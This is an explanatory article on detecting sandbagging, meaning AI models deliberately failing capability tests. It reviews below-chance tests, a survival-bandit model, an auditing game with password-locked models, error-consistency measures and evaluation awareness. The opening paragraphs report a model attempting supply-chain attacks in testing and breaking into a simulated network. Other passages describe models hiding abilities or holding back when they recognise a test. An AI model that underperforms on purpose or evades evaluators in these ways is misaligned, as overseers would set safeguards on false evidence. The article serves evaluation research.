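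In the last of these tests Astra scored 0 per cent, so OpenAI's results rank the two models in the opposite order from AISI's. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, though OpenAI included them in its longer safety document. Both sets of figures may be accurate. OpenAI based its test on what it had learned from the Hugging Face incident, and a model may behave well in the kind of situation its developer has studied but attack in another. A forecast should use the rate from the test most like the situation in question. Neither figure covers ordinary use with the safeguards on.

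AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were not real. A model might attack more freely if it thinks nobody can be hurt, or behave better if it suspects a test.

A rate of attempts is also weak evidence of how long a model's lack of skill will protect anyone. In December AISI published results from a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. A fault in the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had automated protection but no security staff to review and reject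 what an agent sent, as the maintainer did in July.

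## Deliberate failure in AI tests: telling sandbagging from inability

A model that deliberately fails a test gets the same score as one that cannot do the task. Developers and governments often take failure as a sign of inability. That was the natural conclusion when GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into AISI's hardened network. Before a release, they test a model on dangerous tasks, such as hacking, and may decide that it needs fewer safeguards if it fails. A model that failed on purpose would then get the same light safeguards as one that lacked the ability.

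The restraint reading applies to sandbagging, but unlike the London defendants, a sandbagging model gains only if nobody notices that it failed on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone cannot show whether a failure was deliberate. Every detection method therefore depends on an assumption about how sandbaggers or honest failures behave, and most methods tried so far have had problems because that assumption was wrong.

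### Orders and incentives

Much of this research goes back to two experiments from 2024, both described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). In one, van der Weij and colleagues told a model to give a wrong answer whenever the right one might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it gave the right answers under ordinary instructions.

In the second, Meinke and colleagues gave the model the goal of advancing mathematics research and, without telling it to fail, told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. It scored lower than it did without the information about deployment, and it wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform.

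The first model failed because it was ordered to, and the second because the researchers had written an incentive to fail into its instructions. Both teams could see what their model was able to do by running it without the order or the incentive. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging usually has no such comparison, because nobody knows what would make the model perform as well as it can.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

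Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be faking a disability such as memory loss. One method is to ask questions with two possible answers, one of them right. A patient who remembers nothing has to guess, and will average 50 right answers out of 100. The chance that a guesser scores 35 or less is about 0.002. Such a low score suggests that the patient recognises the right answers and avoids them.

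A score near 50 does not rule out deliberate failure, because even people who are faking rarely score below chance. Clinicians therefore combine this test with others. A low score can also be bad luck if an evaluator tests enough models, since about one guesser in 570 will score 35 or less. Questions with a tempting wrong answer could also pull an honest but half-informed model below chance. The test is still attractive for AI because it needs only the model's answers, not access to its inner workings.

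In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the below-chance test on three small language models. He gave each model 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under several kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials. Each question had ten options, so a guesser would get 10 per cent right. One instruction told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. The criterion Cacioli registered in advance required at least three of the twelve combinations of model and subject to fall significantly below chance.

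None did. The lowest score was 15.6 per cent, and the three models got there, or failed to, in different ways:

- Qwen-2.5-7B largely ignored the instruction. Depending on the subject, between 62 and 88 per cent of its answers were the same as when it was trying.
- Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored it too, but where its answers changed, it leaned more heavily on option J, which it had already favoured.
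- Llama-3-8B complied, but by choosing certain letters. It picked E for 32 per cent of its answers and F for 26 per cent, wherever the right answer was.

Because of this habit, Llama's accuracy on physics questions whose right answer was E rose by 33 percentage points when it was supposed to be doing badly. The below-chance test assumes that a model failing deliberately uses the right answer to choose a wrong one, but Llama did not do this.

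When told to pick the least likely option instead, Qwen scored as low as 2.4 per cent and Phi as low as 3 per cent. Those two models could therefore identify right answers and avoid them, but they did not do so when told to underperform. Llama stayed above 10 per cent under every instruction.

Cacioli suggests that evaluators look for a shift in answer positions instead, which would have exposed Llama immediately. But they would need honest answers for comparison, and an evaluator facing a real sandbagger may not have any. Honest models also favour certain letters, as Phi did. Shuffling the options and asking again would help, because an answer based on knowledge should move with its content, while a model that prefers E should keep choosing E. Cacioli kept the order fixed. His result also applies only to small models given a blunt instruction. Larger models may well fail by avoiding right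 answers, in which case the test would work.

### A pattern in the sequence of scores

A different approach is to calculate how a sandbagger should behave and then check whether the scores fit. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) did this for an imaginary agent. In decision theory, a bandit problem (named after slot machines) is one in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain payoffs. In the survival version, the game ends if the agent's running total crosses a limit.

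Here the payoffs are scores for dangerous behaviour, and the agent tries to maximise them. It faces 50 test tasks. If its total reaches the safety limit, the evaluators withdraw it and it gets nothing more. Otherwise, they release it to act freely for a further period. An agent that takes these rules into account will often choose less dangerous actions than it could, because a high score now may forfeit all later payoffs. The longer the period of freedom, the more payoff it will give up during the test.

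The statistical test compares two explanations of a sequence of scores r₁, r₂ and so on. Let f₀ be the probability of the whole sequence if the agent is sandbagging in the best possible way, and f₁ its probability if the agent is honestly incompetent. Each is a product over the tasks:

f₀ = P(r₁ | best choice at task 1) × P(r₂ | best choice at task 2, given the total so far) × …

f₁ = P(r₁ | least dangerous action) × P(r₂ | least dangerous action) × …

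The evaluator concludes that the agent is incompetent if f₁ ÷ f₀ exceeds a chosen value. This ratio is the likelihood ratio from the hospital example, applied to each score in turn.

In the simulation, the most dangerous action scores 90 points 75% of the time, and the least dangerous one does so 1% of the time. With a lenient limit of 1,000 points, a sandbagger typically takes the most dangerous action for the first five to ten tasks and then becomes more careful. The sandbagger is therefore 75 times as likely as the incompetent agent to score 90 on a given early task, and more than 5,000 times as likely to do so on two in a row.

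With a very strict limit, the sandbagger has to choose the least dangerous action almost from the start. It then makes the same choices as the incompetent agent, so the ratio stays near 1 and the scores barely help distinguish the two. Dyer and colleagues generated 10,000 sequences of each kind for each setting. The test was almost perfect at a limit of 500 points, however long the agent expected to be free, but almost useless at a limit of 100 points when the agent expected only 100 steps of freedom.

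A limit that strict would be hard to use anyway. By the simulation's figures, an agent with no dangerous ability would average 120 points over the 50 tasks, so it would often fail too.

The good results depend on strong assumptions. The evaluator has to know the probability of every score under every action, and the limit and period of freedom that the agent believes in. The agent has to plan perfectly, and an honestly incompetent agent has to always take the least dangerous action, whereas a real model is usually good at some tasks and bad at others. Dyer and colleagues tested no language models, and they acknowledge that an advanced agent might sandbag in ways their analysis does not cover. Their practical advice, which needs fewer assumptions, is that sandbagging is easier to detect if the model does not know how strict the test is or how much freedom follows it.

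### Five models and a blind investigation

The most realistic trial of detection methods is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at AISI. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of them sandbaggers. A blue team of about the same size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were or how the red team had made them. A referee enforced the rules.

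The red team password-locked the sandbaggers by training them to do badly on certain tests unless a particular string appeared in the input. Each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test with the password than without it, which proved that it had the ability. The red team also gave some models strange but harmless habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to see whether the blue team would mistake these for deception.

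In the first phase the blue team had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
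| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. After phase one, it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy, but Cedar was a sandbagger. The team had flagged the other sandbagger and all three honest models, so in this small sample it flagged honest models at twice the rate of sandbaggers. The scoring rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its percentages, but that does not explain why it misclassified most of the models.

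Reading transcripts worked badly. Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model, and nobody found them suspicious. An automated reader flagged Baobab as deceptive, partly because its score of 49.9 per cent seemed too close to half to be an accident. Yew, another false alarm, was a copy of the small, trusted model that the blue team was using for comparison, padded to look bigger. The team expected more from a model of that size and took its ordinary mistakes for signs of deceit.

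**Prompting** was no better. The blue team hoped that the right prompt would bring out hidden ability, causing an unusually large improvement. But honest models often improved as much as sandbaggers, sometimes when prompted with irrelevant text such as Bible verses, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

**Probes** did better. A probe is a simple program trained to recognise a pattern in the numbers inside a model as it runs. The blue team's probes were trained to distinguish a model told to act honestly from one told to act dishonestly. This is a crude way of looking inside the agent, as an observer would need to do with Alice at the poker table. The probes gave clearly higher readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to one of Baobab's harmless verbal habits and failed on Oak. The blue team did not trust them enough to act on the Cedar reading, although it was correct.

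**Training on one example** was the most effective method. The blue team trained a model repeatedly on a single correct solution to a test question, then tested it again. One example should teach very little, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. The team exposed Cedar this way. They ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking tasks, but the researchers later found that Oak would have improved by about 35 points, which they think would have been enough to show that it was sandbagging.

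Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and so did the trusted comparison model on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the game they had seen. The size of the improvement can also mislead. Oak gained about 35 points from the example but only 13 from its password, so most of the larger gain may have been ordinary learning.

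After the game, the researchers added random noise to the models' weights to see if this would disrupt whatever was suppressing the ability. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9 per cent when a model was sandbagging and 4 per cent when it was not. The difference is real but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

An earlier practice game shows how much these results depend on the red team's effort. In that game, the sandbaggers were simpler and the models had no strange habits. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and accused no honest model. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag undetectably without special training, though they cannot be sure. The study used only ten models and one blue team, which is too few to give reliable error rates.

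Training on an example was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. It brought every sandbagger up to full performance, so an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do could train it first and test it afterwards, without settling why it had failed before. However, password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own, and open-ended work such as research may have no correct solution to show. Forecasters also still need to know why the model failed, because a model that hid one ability may hide others. Oak failed only at hacking, and training it on other subjects did not reveal that.

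### Scattered and consistent errors

An evaluator can also ask a model the same question many times. If its wrong answers vary, it probably doesn't know the right one, but if it makes the same mistake every time, the mistake has a systematic cause, which might be intent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They divide a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from each other:

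error = bias² + variance

Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are correct on average. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, from models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini.

The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more scattered their errors became. This held even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were at least as scattered as those of smaller models. Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will tend to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

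If models' errors scatter more as their reasoning gets longer, someone investigating a failed test would expect scattered errors on a long, difficult task and would look more closely at a consistent failure. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* points out that the cause may lie in the questions, because a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is reasoning. An investigator could still use the correlation, because the objection concerns only its explanation.

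A more serious problem is that consistent errors can have innocent causes. A model whose training left out a fact, or taught it a wrong one, may make the same mistake every time without intending to fail. Hägele and colleagues note that a badly specified training objective also produces bias (consistent error), and they expect bias to dominate in such cases as models become more capable. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity (a tendency to act a certain way). He adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. One of the paper's authors replied that this was correct. Another accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, and preferred something like consistency of errors across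 samples.

The measure can also miss deliberate failure. The author who replied expects a deceptive model to show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody wanted. But a model can fail consistently while varying its wrong answers. The table calculates the measure for three simple models, using a version based on squared differences, one of those the paper tried.

| What the model does | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
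|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Avoids the right answer and picks any other at random | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a question has two options, a model that deliberately avoids the right answer looks as consistent as possible. With ten options, its answers scatter almost as much as an honest guesser's, while a model with a gap in its training still has a scatter score of 0 and looks like the one sandbagging. Evaluators should therefore look at accuracy as well as scatter, since the avoider gets nothing right and the guesser gets one in ten.

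Consistent failure is better evidence that a model is failing deliberately when it depends on how dangerous the task is rather than how hard it is. Suppose a model fails the same step of a hacking task in all 30 runs but completes an equally hard step whenever the program is harmless. A missing fact would not usually produce that pattern, but training meant to remove dangerous knowledge could, so the evaluator would also need to know what the developer had tried to remove.

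### When the model recognises the test

A model can hold back for a test only if some cue lets it recognise the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. Such a rise makes every test result weaker evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

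Evaluators can check for sandbagging by comparing runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 40 per cent of the runs where it does not mention a test and in 10 per cent of those where it does. If it mentions a test in 2 per cent of runs, its overall score is 39 per cent. If that rises to 20.6 per cent, its overall score is 34 per cent, which looks like a small loss of skill. Evaluators see the 30-point gap only if they score the two groups separately. The gap would still not prove sandbagging, since the strangest and hardest tasks may also be those that most resemble tests. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so it may have been aware of the test in some of the other runs too.

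Summerfield and colleagues think the term "evaluation awareness" implies too much. One study behind the term showed models a transcript and asked whether it came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, but recognising a test in someone else's transcript is different from realising that one is being tested. They observe that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The objection has less force when a model remarks on the test during its own run and then acts differently, as Gemini 4 Argon did when it decided against sabotage.

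Models may also be wrong about what evaluators are checking, as OpenAI's agents were when they held back their flags in July 2026. Such a mistake can lower a model's score even when the model is trying to pass.

### Reading intent into prompted behaviour

*Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on deceptive AI to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers reported remarkable successes, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed video recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI like most of the auditing team, argue that research on deceptive AI is making similar mistakes by relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions, and describing what models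 do in words made for human intentions.

The first of the 2024 experiments is one of their examples. The paper warned governments about sandbagging, but the model had been following an instruction to give wrong answers. The result is just as likely if models simply tend to follow instructions, which would not be worrying. It shows that a model has the capability to underperform selectively but provides no evidence about its propensity to do so. The same is true of the password-locked models and of Cacioli's.

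The criticism is weaker against the second experiment, which had a control condition and did not tell the model to fail. But the researchers supplied both a goal and a reason to fail, and a model that picks up on such heavy hints may be playing the role they suggest. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to an actor, whose performance as a gangster tells us little about how he behaves at home.

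One reply is that motive does not matter for a safety test. If a model can do something dangerous but scores as though it cannot, the safeguards will be too weak whether it was scheming, playing a part or obeying instructions. Taylor and colleagues list several routes to a misleading score that do not require the model to scheme, including a dishonest developer who trains it to fail and a clumsy attempt to delete dangerous knowledge that only hides it. This argument is a good reason to study detection with models that people have made to sandbag, but it is not evidence that other models sandbag.

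A second reply is that researchers have already acted on some of the criticisms. The auditing game included honest models as controls, and its count of false alarms turned out to be the most important result. Cacioli registered his prediction in advance and reported that it failed. The 2026 incidents also provide some of the evidence about propensity that was missing in 2025, since nobody asked OpenAI's agents to hide their flags. Summerfield and colleagues do not deny that models might scheme, and say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

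Their paper also suggests a useful control, which is to keep an experiment's structure but replace the menacing story with a dull one. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers could tell one group of runs that a score above 50 per cent means the model will not be deployed, and tell another that such a score means the results will go into a blue folder. If scores drop in both groups, the model is responding to the mention of a threshold. If they drop only in the first group, it is responding to the consequence, which is much closer to what an evaluator fears.
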